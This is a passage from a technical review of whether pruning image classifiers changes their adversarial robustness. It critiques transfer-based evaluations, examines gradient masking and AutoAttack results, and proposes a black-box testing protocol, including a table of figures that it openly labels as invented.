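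The gain of 3.68 points also depends on the network, since pruning filters lowered VGG16's accuracy under FGSM by 2.21 points. A pruned network can show a gain without inheriting the original's weights. When Jordao and Pedrini trained a pruned ResNet56 from new random weights, its accuracy under FGSM was 1.64 or 3.64 points above the original's, depending on the length of training. All of these results come from FGSM, a single-step attack, and the networks could rank differently under a stronger one.

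O'Brien Weiss and colleagues found the same gap between B and C with PGD. They pruned four kinds of CIFAR-10 network to between a half and a thirty-second of their original size, attacked them with ten steps and a budget of eight brightness levels, and averaged three runs. The pruned networks were more vulnerable to adversarial examples made on themselves than to examples made on the original networks.

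In almost all cases, as pruning got heavier, the pruned network's accuracy on adversarial examples made for the original network rose up to a point and then fell. Its accuracy under direct attack showed no consistent trend, and was never high enough for O'Brien Weiss and colleagues to consider pruning a defence. A researcher who tested only the transferred examples could have concluded that moderately heavy pruning makes networks more robust.

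### When the attack is too strong or too weak to compare networks

In 2023, Vora and colleagues concluded that pruning leaves adversarial robustness about the same. They removed 10% to 50% of the filters from four kinds of network, using three rules to choose them, and tested the pruned networks with seven attacks. They describe the attacker as a relaxed white-box adversary. The attacker generates all the adversarial examples on unpruned "base" networks and receives no output from the pruned ones.

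The table shows part of their CIFAR-10 results, for networks from which they removed the filters with the smallest L2 norms. The ranges cover all five levels of pruning.

| Attack on the base network | MobileNet, base | MobileNet, pruned | ResNet50, base | ResNet50, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 0.3 | 7.4% | 4.1–6.7% | 7.8% | 7.1–8.3% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.2 | 12.0% | 11.1–12.8% | 15.4% | 11.9–13.6% |
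| DeepFool | 40.7% | 41.8–43.0% | 37.1% | 33.8–40.4% |
| C&W | 67.5% | 63.6–65.8% | 68.3% | 60.4–72.7% |

The PGD budget is about 77 brightness levels, nearly ten times the common limit on CIFAR-10. All the networks in the PGD row score below 10%, the accuracy of random guessing among ten classes. Their accuracies are close together because none can fall much further.

With a budget this large, the source of the gradients makes little difference. PGD examples made on ResNet50 reduced the unpruned MobileNet's accuracy to 12.5%, compared with 7.4% for examples made on a MobileNet. Such a test can't show whether a pruned network is easier or harder to attack than its base.

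The C&W attack, which looks for small perturbations, causes the opposite problem. Vora and colleagues ran it for only ten iterations, and every network kept at least 58% accuracy. When accuracy under attack is this high, differences in accuracy on unaltered images affect the comparison. The base networks were trained for only ten epochs, so fine-tuning after pruning often improved them. MobileNet's accuracy on unaltered images, for example, rose from 79.2% to 83.7% after it lost a tenth of its filters.

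Subtracting each network's accuracy under attack from its ordinary accuracy removes most of this effect. The table gives this difference in percentage points for the C&W attack, calculated from the published accuracies for the same L2 rule.

| Network tested | Loss on examples from its own base | Loss on examples from ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet, base | 11.7 | 0.7 |
| MobileNet, pruned | 14.8–18.6 | 0.2–1.9 |
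| DenseNet121, base | 11.2 | 0.3 |
| DenseNet121, pruned | 14.4–18.1 | 0.4–1.6 |
| VGG19, base | 12.4 | 1.1 |
| VGG19, pruned | 11.3–12.4 | 0.6–1.1 |

Adversarial examples made with ResNet50 barely affected the other architectures, but those made with the original, unpruned version of a network lowered the pruned version's accuracy by 11 to 19 points. This agrees with the results of Jordao and Pedrini. For attacks with small perturbations, the original network is a much better surrogate than one with a different architecture.

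The pruned versions of MobileNet and DenseNet121 also lost more accuracy than their bases, although the attack was made for the bases. Vora and colleagues compare only the accuracies after the attack, where the pruned networks' better performance on ordinary images hides much of this difference. The cause is unclear and VGG19 shows no such pattern, but "comparable robustness" is too simple a description of these results.

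Vora and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether the attacker has the base network itself, so it is also unclear which network supplied the gradients. When they explain the weak C&W results, they describe a surrogate with similar training. If the gradients came from a separately trained copy, the losses of 11 to 19 points would reflect shared architecture and data, not inherited weights.

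Other results show larger differences. When Vora and colleagues removed 10% of the filters with a geometric-median rule, MobileNet's accuracy on the base network's PGD examples rose from 7.4% to 18.3%. DenseNet121's accuracy rose from 4.5% to 18.6% under Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Both gains disappeared when the researchers removed 20% of the filters. They attribute this to how their software schedules pruning and fine-tuning.

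### Universal perturbations

In 2020, Matachana and colleagues found that universal perturbations transferred poorly between full and pruned networks. They computed each perturbation from one network's gradients, let it change every pixel value by up to ten brightness levels, and added it to images for the other networks. These attacks, which they call black-box transfer attacks, used no output from the receiving networks. Under white-box attacks, the pruned networks were not clearly more robust than the full one.

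The results depended on the kind of pruning. Matachana and colleagues report that soft filter pruning, the method they used to prune during training, produced networks with very different internal features. This can protect them against universal perturbations from other networks.

This protection may have little to do with the missing filters. Soft filter pruning removed only 10% of the filters in each layer, but it apparently involved a separate training run. A second full network, trained from other random weights, might have resisted the patterns just as well. The experiment includes no such network, so it can't distinguish the effect of pruning from that of separate training.

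The success measure also favours networks that make fewer errors before any attack. Matachana and colleagues count every misclassified image as an evasion, including those the network gets wrong without a perturbation. On CIFAR-10, the full network's error rate before any attack was 6.0%, while the plain soft-filter-pruned network's was 20.5%. Counting these errors makes the pruned network look easier to fool, so the evasion rates may understate its protection against transfer.

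The results also depended on the data. Soft filter pruning helped against targeted universal perturbations on CIFAR-10, but Matachana and colleagues observed different behaviour on SVHN, a data set of house numbers, and concluded that robustness depends on the application. The change of task was modest, since both data sets have small images of the same size.

Parekh and colleagues extended the transfer experiments to compressed vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them as a sequence. Their pruned models discard patches instead of weights, so they may also discard part of the perturbation, which makes the attacker's problem different from that in the other studies.

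### Networks that resist only their original's attacks

It is possible to prune a network in a way that defeats the original's adversarial examples without removing the network's own. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues did this with greedy adversarial pruning. They first make adversarial versions of the training images on the original network, then give each weight θₙ the score

s(θₙ) = −Σ ∂L(θ, x_adv, y) / ∂θₙ

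where the sum runs over the training images. The weights with the lowest scores go first. These are the weights for which a small increase would most raise the loss on the adversarial images.

The score is a rough guide because it ignores the weight's sign and because fine-tuning changes the remaining weights after deletion. Deleting a weight sets it to zero, which lowers a positive weight but raises a negative one. To a first approximation, deletion therefore reduces the loss on the adversarial images only if the weight is positive.

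The method still worked well against transferred attacks when it was applied across the whole network. Accuracy on adversarial examples made for the original network was never far below ordinary accuracy for any of the four kinds of network, at any level of compression. But PGD attacks that used the pruned networks' own gradients succeeded too often for the method to count as a defence. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues conclude that the pruning changes the space of adversarial examples without eliminating it.

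Their transfer test was also easy for this method, because both the pruning and the test used adversarial versions of training images, generated using the original network. The pruned network therefore faced the same kind of input, and perhaps some of the same images, that had determined which weights to delete. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe the result as better accuracy on a known set of adversarial inputs.

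Randomly pruned networks also resisted transferred attacks at low compression, although random pruning reduced ordinary accuracy more than the other methods did. A pruning mask chosen without knowledge of the attack can therefore move the decision boundary enough that many adversarial examples made for the original network fail.

An attacker can also search directly for images that fool only the compressed network. Yu, Chen and colleagues published such an attack in *Spear* (2024), with the same aim as DIVA. They object to the usual practice of testing a compressed network only on adversarial examples made on the dense network.

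The attack trains a generator, a network that turns an ordinary image into an adversarial one. The training loss rewards perturbations that make the dense and compressed networks disagree. A second network is trained to distinguish the altered images from the originals, which pushes the generator towards changes that are hard to see. The weights of the dense and compressed networks stay fixed during training. The attacker has both models, so this is a white-box attack.

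When Spear attacked a ResNet-50 for ImageNet with 90% of its weights removed, accuracy fell to 50.6% at ε = 0.01 and 19.8% at ε = 0.1. A plot of classification results shows that the attack had little effect on the dense network. For object detection, Yu and colleagues list Spear's effect only on the compressed detectors, so their tables don't show whether the dense ones were spared.

Spear did only modestly better than ordinary attacks against the compressed detectors. Yu and colleagues measured average precision, which scores how accurately a detector finds and labels objects. For a detector called RetinaNet with 90% of its weights removed, PGD at ε = 0.1 lowered the score to 31.3 and Spear to 30.4. The paper doesn't make clear whether PGD used the dense or the compressed detector's gradients.

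### A large gain reported in 2026

Researchers still report that pruning improves robustness. In *Domain-Aware Pruning* (August 2026), Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini describe a method that removes weights tied to one style of image. They train a ResNet-50 on several styles, called domains, and are more likely to remove a weight if its loss gradients have different signs in different domains.

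The method learns only the mask, M. The surviving weights keep the values they had in the dense network, θ, with no fine-tuning, so the pruned network is f(x; M ⊙ θ). An attacker with the dense network would lack only M, and couldn't work it out from the sizes of the weights because it depends on training with images from several domains.

Sazdar and colleagues compared the dense network with a version that had 80% of its weights removed. The table shows some of the results on PACS, a set of images in four styles such as photographs and cartoons. The source domains are the styles used in training, and the target domain is a style left out of training.

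| Attack | Dense, source domains | Pruned, source domains | Dense, target domain | Pruned, target domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 96.2% | 84.4% | 85.2% |
| FGSM, 2/255 | 80.5% | 88.4% | 62.7% | 70.9% |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 65.1% | 71.5% | 46.4% | 50.0% |
| PGD, 2/255 | 35.5% | 69.3% | 24.4% | 46.2% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 5.7% | 12.4% | 4.4% | 4.1% |

In the source domains, the pruned network's accuracy advantage under PGD is 34 percentage points when the attack can change each pixel by up to two brightness levels, and about seven points when the limit is eight. In the target domain, the advantage is 22 points at two levels and disappears at eight. On OfficeHome, which has 65 classes, pruning lowered ordinary accuracy in the source domains from 82.0% to 78.3% but raised accuracy under PGD at two levels from 19.1% to 34.5%.

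How to interpret these figures depends on which network's gradients the attacks used. In the section on adversarial attacks, Sazdar and colleagues give the budgets, step sizes and numbers of steps, but don't say which network they used to make the images. If they attacked each network separately, the gain is C − A, a fair white-box comparison. If they made the images on the dense network and tested them on both, the gain is B − A, which includes any effectiveness the attack lost in transfer.

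The results at eight brightness levels suggest that each network was attacked separately. PGD reduced both the dense and the pruned network to about 4% accuracy on the target domain. If the images had been made using the dense network, they would have fooled the pruned one equally well, even though it lacks 80% of the weights. That is possible, because the surviving weights are identical, but a simpler explanation is that each network was attacked using its own gradients. Sazdar and colleagues also attribute the gain to a smoother loss around each image, which would make sense for a white-box test.

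Even on this reading, the evidence is limited. PGD took at most ten steps, and the published comparison includes no gradient-free attack that could reveal gradient masking. The attacks also used no information from querying the pruned network, so they don't directly test its robustness to an attacker who can see only its outputs.

### Which conclusions survive?

The table lists what each attacker used. "Nothing" in the third column means that the attacker received no outputs from the pruned network before the final test.

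| Study | Source of the gradients | Information from the pruned network | Researchers' description | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, FGSM and PGD | The network under attack | Its gradients | White-box | Lower accuracy after pruning under FGSM |
| Wang and colleagues, substitute attack | A substitute | Its predictions | Black-box | 59.6% before pruning, 59.2% and 52.6% after |
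| Zhao and colleagues | The original, in the disputed test | Nothing | A numbered scenario | Attacks still work after light pruning |
| Matachana and colleagues | Another full or compressed network | Nothing | Black-box transfer | Limited transfer of universal perturbations |
| Jordao and Pedrini | Each of four networks in turn | Nothing, except in white-box tests | Adversarial transferability | 32.73% from the original, 25.28% from itself |
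| O'Brien Weiss and colleagues | The original or the pruned network | Nothing or its gradients | Transfer or adversarial accuracy | Greedy pruning resists only the transfer attack |
| Vora and colleagues | A base network | Nothing | Relaxed white-box | Similar accuracy, often close to the floor |
| Yu and colleagues, Spear | The dense and compressed networks | Its gradients | White-box | Images that fool mainly the compressed network |
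| Sazdar and colleagues | Not named; probably each network's own | Probably its gradients | FGSM and PGD attacks | 35.5% before pruning, 69.3% after, on PACS |

The best-supported conclusion is that many attacks crafted on an original network still work after ordinary pruning. This holds for several architectures and for both single-step and iterative attacks. Matachana and colleagues' universal perturbations are a partial exception, and engineers can use greedy adversarial pruning to deliberately prevent attacks from transferring to the pruned network.

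Adversarial examples made for the original network are much weaker evidence that pruning protects a network than examples made for the pruned network itself. For ResNet56, two-thirds of the apparent protection disappeared when the attacker used the pruned network's own gradients. Testing the claim that pruning leaves robustness unchanged requires attacks that are weak enough for some networks to withstand but strong enough that ordinary accuracy doesn't determine the result.

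White-box results also vary across pruned networks. Under FGSM at ε = 0.1, Wang and colleagues' weight-pruned digit classifier was 23 points less accurate than the original. Pruning raised ResNet56's accuracy under FGSM by almost four points and lowered VGG16's by about two. The effect depends on the network, the pruning method and the attack, so a result for one pruned network shouldn't replace testing another.

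These studies offer little evidence about attackers who can query a pruned network. Some comes from Wang and colleagues' substitute attack and from the Square Attack tests by Li, Qiu and colleagues. Against the substitute attack, on a single data set of handwritten digits, the weight-pruned network did about as well as the original, and the filter-pruned network did seven points worse.

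## How should a pruned network be tested under black-box access?

To measure how well a pruned network withstands an outsider, a researcher has to let the attacker query that network. The researcher also has to run the same attack separately on the original network to find out whether pruning made a difference. The following protocol does both and adds three attacks that help interpret the results.

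1. State the norm, the perturbation budget, the query budget and the outputs that the attacker can read.
2. Select test images that the original and every pruned network classify correctly, and report each network's ordinary accuracy as well.
3. Run a score-based attack and a decision-based attack afresh on each network, with the same images, budgets and random seeds.
4. Record how many queries each success took, and plot the success rate against the number of queries.
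5. Run a strong white-box attack on each network, using that network's own gradients.
6. Make adversarial examples on an independently trained surrogate and test every network on them.
7. Make adversarial examples on the original, test the pruned networks on them, and label the result "transfer from the original network".

### What the attacker may know

A black-box test assumes that the network's weights stay secret. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) accepts a secret in a defence only if the owner can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it through queries.

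If the weights of a pruned network inside a product leak, the firm has to train a new network and send it to every device. Queries also reveal something about the weights, as the linear example showed in an extreme form. A good black-box result therefore applies only to one kind of attacker, and only while the weights stay secret. Carlini and colleagues point out that robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to black-box attacks, but not the other way round.

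### Which images to use

According to Suya and colleagues, researchers usually test black-box attacks only on images that the target classifies correctly. Two targets have different sets of such images. In *Samples on Thin Ice*, Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2023) compared twelve pruned CIFAR-10 networks with their originals. Across the twelve pairs, the images that only the original classified correctly made up 3.2% to 6.0% of the test set, and those that only the pruned network classified correctly made up 1.1% to 5.0%.

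Testing only on images that both networks classify correctly makes the comparison fair, but it also makes both networks look more robust than they are. Piras and colleagues measured how far each image lies from the original network's decision boundary. In 89% to 96% of random pairs, an image that the network misclassified only after pruning was closer to the boundary than one it still classified correctly. Images close to the boundary are the easiest to attack, and the shared set leaves many of them out. A paper should therefore also report robust accuracy on the whole test set, alongside ordinary accuracy.

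### Two query attacks on each network

The Square Attack is a good choice for the score-based attack because it compares the network's scores for whole images and doesn't estimate gradients. For the decision-based attack, RayS suits an L∞ budget and HopSkipJump suits an L2 budget.

Carlini and colleagues recommend trying at least one attack of each kind. A network that returns thresholded confidences can defeat a score-based attack without losing any of its adversarial examples. Decision-based attacks take many more queries, but a defence is less likely to block them by accident. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) makes the same point about score-based attacks and adds that an attacker who sees only labels is the more practical threat. The case for including a label-only attack is now stronger because *Random Logit Scaling*, *Dashed Line Defense* and other 2026 papers propose defences specifically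 against score-based attacks.

RayS searches in a fixed order, so it needs only one run. The Square Attack and HopSkipJump make random choices, so the researcher should repeat them with a few seeds. With the same seed, the Square Attack starts from the same stripes on both networks, so any difference after the first query comes from the networks, though its later choices diverge.

Using the same attack settings on every network can be unfair, because they may suit one network better than another. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which describes new attacks on thirteen published defences, requires a strong evaluation adapted to the defence before anyone claims robustness. A researcher can instead tune each attack separately on each network, using the same number of trials and images outside the test set. Tuning also queries the target, so the researcher should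 report those queries too.

### Success as a curve

An attack's success rate depends on how many queries the researcher allows. If pruning makes a network quicker to fool but leaves about as many images vulnerable in the end, the pruned and original networks will have different success rates after, say, 100 queries but similar ones after 5,000. Plotting success rate against the number of queries shows both the early difference and the later similarity.

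The curve is easy to misread for the Square Attack, because the size of the squares depends on the planned number of queries. In a run of 10,000 queries, Andriushchenko and colleagues halve the area of the squares at queries 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000. For a shorter run, they shrink this schedule in proportion. By query 900, a run planned for 10,000 queries has halved the area three times, while a run planned for 1,000 has halved it eight times, so its squares have about a thirty-second of the area. The early part of a long run therefore understates how well an attack can do when the attacker knows the limit is 1,000 queries. The researcher should plan the same number of queries for every network, state that number beside the curve, and run a separate attack for any small query budget that matters.

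### The white-box reference and gradient masking

An attacker who has the network's weights can also run any black-box attack, so if a black-box attack succeeds more often than the white-box attack in the test, the white-box attack isn't working properly.

The likely cause is usually gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways a defence can make its gradients unreliable. The network may include an operation that is numerically unstable or has no useful slope. It may make random choices, so that a gradient computed for one choice is wrong for the next. Or the computation may be so deep that the gradient becomes extremely small or extremely large. They examined nine defences from one 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness and found that seven relied on such effects. Their attacks defeated six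 of the seven completely and the other partially.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) describes how easily a developer can accidentally remove the gradients, make them too small or hide them in noise.

A black-box attack that beats a white-box one is the main warning sign for this protocol, since the researcher runs both anyway. Athalye and colleagues list four others:

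- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- An attack with an unlimited perturbation budget fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
- A larger perturbation budget doesn't raise the success rate.

Carlini and colleagues advise comparing white-box and black-box attacks on each image as well as on average. A white-box attack can have a higher overall success rate and still fail on images where the black-box attack succeeds. More than a handful of such images is a reason to look for gradient masking.

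Athalye and colleagues warned that the five signs of masked gradients may not cover every case, but researchers began to use them as a complete test anyway. In response, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defences that add random noise inside the network, and concluded in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs aren't conclusive. A pruned network may therefore have masked gradients even if it shows none of the signs. If it does show one, the cause may only be a badly tuned PGD attack, but its measured white-box robust accuracy is too high whether the cause is the attack or masked gradients.

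### Why quantised networks need this check

Pruning alone leaves a network differentiable, because the mask only sets some weights to zero. But engineers often also quantise pruned networks, which can destroy their gradients.

Rounding the weights does little harm, since the result is an ordinary network with slightly different weights. Rounding the activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next, causes the problem. Suppose a layer rounds its activations to multiples of 0.02. Values of 0.503 and 0.507 both become 0.50, so moving from one to the other doesn't change the output. The slope of the rounding step is zero almost everywhere, and backpropagation multiplies the gradient by that slope.

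Athalye and colleagues get round this with a method called backward pass differentiable approximation. The attacker runs the network forwards with the rounding in place. On the way back, they replace the rounding with a smooth function that gives nearly the same values. The simplest replacement is the identity function, which has a slope of 1. If g is the rounding step and f is the rest of the network, then

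∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may take more steps, but it points somewhere useful.

Shen, Edalati and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices*, ran seven attacks on pruned networks but only three on networks with 8-bit weights and activations, because their software could not run a backward pass through the quantised networks. They conclude that quantised networks are more robust than pruned ones, but they also cite an earlier finding that quantisation causes gradient masking, which makes networks look more robust to gradient-based attacks. The Square Attack and RayS need only forward passes, so they would have run on all of these networks without changes. Attacks that estimate gradients from tiny changes to the input would be a poor substitute, because rounding can erase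 their effect.

### Why AutoAttack includes the Square Attack

AutoAttack is a convenient choice for the white-box reference, although one of its four attacks is black-box. Two of them are versions of Auto-PGD, which halves its step size when progress stalls and then restarts from the best image so far. One version maximises the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a loss that Croce and Hein designed to withstand the rescaling of logits:

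DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. For a correctly classified image with logits 5, 3 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all three logits by 1,000 leaves this loss at −0.5 but would make the gradient of the cross-entropy loss vanish. AutoAttack uses a targeted version of this loss. AutoAttack's third attack, FAB, is a white-box attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation. The fourth is the Square Attack, with 5,000 queries per image.

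Croce and Hein included the Square Attack because it does not use gradients, so it is unlikely to fail on the same networks as the other three attacks. AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds. The robust accuracies of three CIFAR-10 networks in the table show why this matters. Mądry and colleagues published one network in 2018, and groups led by Xiao and Pang published the others in 2020. The perturbation budget was about eight brightness levels.

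| Attack | Mądry | Xiao | Pang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy claimed by the developers | 47.0% | 52.4% | 31.4% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 44.8% | 40.0% | 89.5% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 44.3% | 32.3% | 0.0% |
| FAB, targeted | 44.8% | 79.3% | 0.0% |
| Square Attack | 53.1% | 20.4% | 35.8% |
| All four combined | 44.0% | 18.5% | 0.0% |

On Mądry's network, the Square Attack is weaker than the best white-box attack, as expected, and leaves accuracy about nine points higher. On Xiao's network, it beats all three white-box attacks, so a researcher who didn't run it would have overestimated robust accuracy by about 12 points or more. On Pang's network, it leaves 35.8% accuracy, which is low enough to show that Auto-PGD with cross-entropy failed, but the other two white-box attacks reduce accuracy to zero. A black-box test therefore can't replace white-box tests, even when it gives a lower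 accuracy than one of them.

Accuracy under AutoAttack is a combined figure that doesn't show how the network fared under black-box access, so researchers should report the Square Attack result separately. *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2023) tests its pruned networks on complete test sets with PGD, Auto-PGD, AutoAttack and an attack using C&W's loss. These tests cover most of the necessary attacks, but the protocol also requires a decision-based attack and a query curve.

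### What happened when researchers repeated the tests

In 2023, Piras and colleagues used AutoAttack to test ATMC, ADMM and HYDRA, three well-known methods that combine pruning with adversarial training. They pruned two kinds of network with each method, removing 90% or 95% of the weights, and attacked all twelve pruned networks on the same 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. PGD had been the strongest attack in the original ATMC and ADMM papers. The table shows the robust accuracies.

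| Method and network | Reported, 90% removed | Reported, 95% removed | AutoAttack, 90% removed | AutoAttack, 95% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATMC, ResNet-34 | 43.8% | 43.2% | 38.2% | 36.3% |
| ATMC, ResNet-18 | 41.8% | 42.8% | 36.9% | 35.7% |
| ADMM, ResNet-18 | 43.4% | 44.2% | 44.1% | 43.0% |
| ADMM, VGG-16 | 43.6% | 44.0% | 40.5% | 38.2% |
| HYDRA, WideResNet-28-4 | 55.2% | 54.2% | 52.8% | 50.9% |
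| HYDRA, VGG-16 | 49.5% | 48.7% | 46.7% | 45.1% |

AutoAttack found lower robustness than the reported figure for eleven of the twelve networks, by up to seven points. (The paper lists a drop of 2.23 points for ATMC's ResNet-18 at 90%, but its own accuracies differ by 4.93.)

The weaker tests overestimated robust accuracy by more at 95% pruning than at 90% in all six rows. In three rows, the reported accuracy even rises with heavier pruning, whereas under AutoAttack it falls in every row. With 1,000 images, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so no single fall is convincing, but six out of six are unlikely to be due to chance. A weak attack can therefore inflate the scores and also make heavier pruning appear to improve robustness when it reduces it.

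The 2024 benchmark by Piras and colleagues covers more methods. They found 26 in the literature, only nine of which had been tested with AutoAttack in their original papers, though a few of the others were older than AutoAttack. They retrained and pruned networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with the 11 methods whose code they could use. They removed 50%, 75% or 90% of the parameters when pruning whole filters, and 90%, 95% or 99% when pruning single weights. They then attacked each network with AutoAttack on the full test set, using a perturbation budget of 8/255.

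For the four methods that could be compared on CIFAR-10, the original papers' PGD results were 1.7 to 6.4 points higher. Retraining may explain part of this gap, and some of the sparsities didn't match exactly.

The benchmark also includes the unpruned networks, which allows a fair comparison before and after pruning. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, pruned by removing individual weights. RADMM is the ADMM method from 2023, and HARP is Zhao and Wressnegger's method.

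| Method | Original | 90% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADMM | 44.4% | 43.7% | 42.6% | 37.2% |
| HYDRA | 46.9% | 43.3% | 42.5% | 38.8% |
| HARP | 49.5% | 45.4% | 45.7% | 45.5% |
| PwoA | 49.5% | 45.4% | 41.3% | 29.0% |

HARP and PwoA pruned the same original network, but at 99% sparsity one pruned version is 16 points more robust than the other. Even a perfect evaluation of the original would therefore be a poor guide to the robustness of either.

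Piras and colleagues also used a minimum-norm attack, which gives the robust accuracy at every perturbation budget in a single run, whereas AutoAttack needs a separate run for each. They tuned the attack's settings for each network on 2,048 images and ran it on the rest. Among the three best methods, HARP did best at small budgets, FlyingBird around 8/255, and HYDRA at large budgets. A ranking at the standard budget may not hold at another, so the query attacks should also cover at least one smaller and one larger budget.

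### Two transfer attacks with different purposes

The independent surrogate represents an outsider who has similar data but can't query the product. The researcher trains it from new random weights and uses it to attack both the original and the pruned networks. The comparison is fair because neither network supplied the gradients for the attack. If the networks were adversarially trained, the surrogate should be too, since Djilani and colleagues found that attacks made with ordinary surrogates transfer badly to robust targets.

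There is good reason to include a transfer attack from the original, unpruned network in the protocol. Carlini and colleagues advise anyone testing a defence to run a transfer attack from a substitute "as similar to the defended model as possible", because such an attack can get past masked gradients. For a pruned network, the original is an obvious candidate. This advice doesn't justify calling the attack black-box, because it is meant to give the tester every advantage, including knowledge that an outsider may lack.

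Carlini and colleagues also recommend adversarial examples that the substitute model assigns to a wrong class with high confidence. DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary, so its examples are a poor choice here.

### An invented example

The figures in this table are invented. An engineer removes 90% of the weights from an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and tests both versions on 1,000 images that both classify correctly. The perturbation budget is 8/255, and the percentages are robust accuracies.

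| Attack (invented results) | Original | Pruned | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with the original's gradients | 55% | 68% | +13 |
| PGD with each network's own gradients | 55% | 51% | −4 |
| PGD with an independent surrogate's gradients | 76% | 75% | −1 |
| Square Attack, after 100 queries | 88% | 83% | −5 |
| Square Attack, after 1,000 queries | 71% | 67% | −4 |
| Square Attack, after 5,000 queries | 62% | 59% | −3 |
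| RayS, after 10,000 queries | 64% | 61% | −3 |
| At least one of these attacks | 54% | 50% | −4 |

An engineer who made adversarial examples only on the original would report that pruning raised "black-box robustness" by 13 points. In the notation used earlier, A is 55, B is 68 and C is 51, so

13 = (68 − 51) + (51 − 55) = 17 − 4

The attack became 17 points less effective in transfer, which more than hides the pruned network's real four-point loss of robustness. The pruned network is slightly easier to fool under every attack that treats the two networks alike. The Square Attack and RayS are also less effective than PGD with each network's own gradients, so there is no sign of gradient masking. If the Square Attack had cut the pruned network's accuracy to 45%, the engineer would have had to distrust the 51% measured under PGD and repair the white-box attack.

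Whether a difference of three points is meaningful depends on whether both networks were tested on the same images. Suppose they were, and that out of 1,000 images the Square Attack fools only the pruned network on 90, fools only the original on 60, and has the same result for both on the rest. If pruning made no difference, the gap between the two counts would have a standard error of about √150, or 12 images. The observed gap of 30 is about 2.5 times that, which would rarely happen by chance. If the engineer had used a different random 1,000 images for each network, the standard error would have been about 22, and the same gap would have been unremarkable.

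This calculation accounts only for chance in the choice of images. Fine-tuning also involves chance, so the engineer should prune and fine-tune the original network several times before drawing conclusions about the pruning method.

### Do query attacks cost too much?

Running query attacks on every network takes more computation than making one set of adversarial examples on the original, but the invented example would still need less than an hour and a half on a graphics card that classifies 10,000 small images per second. With up to 5,000 queries per image for the Square Attack and 10,000 for RayS, 1,000 images take at most 15 million queries per network. Running the Square Attack with two more random seeds adds at most 10 million per network, so the total for two networks is at most 50 million. The actual number is lower because the Square Attack stops at its first success.

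Training a robust pruned network takes more computation than these query attacks. Zhao and Wressnegger pruned for 20 epochs and fine-tuned for 100 on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. With ten PGD steps and one weight update for each image, that makes about 66 million forward-and-backward passes through the network. The query attacks take at most 25 million forward passes per network. Researchers already do part of this computation when they use AutoAttack. For the twelve networks that Piras and colleagues tested in 2023, the Square Attack alone could use up to 60 million queries in total.

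The objection is stronger for a network that runs only on a device. Running both attacks once could take up to 15 million queries, which at 20 images per second is more than eight days. The engineer can run the full test on a server copy that reproduces the device's arithmetic, then run each attack once on the device with 100 of the images, which takes at most about 21 hours.

If this test is still too large to run, it is better to use fewer images than fewer queries per image. Testing on a quarter of the images doubles the standard error, which readers can see from the reported sample size. Cutting the queries to a quarter makes both networks look more robust than they are, because the attack misses adversarial examples that a patient attacker would find.
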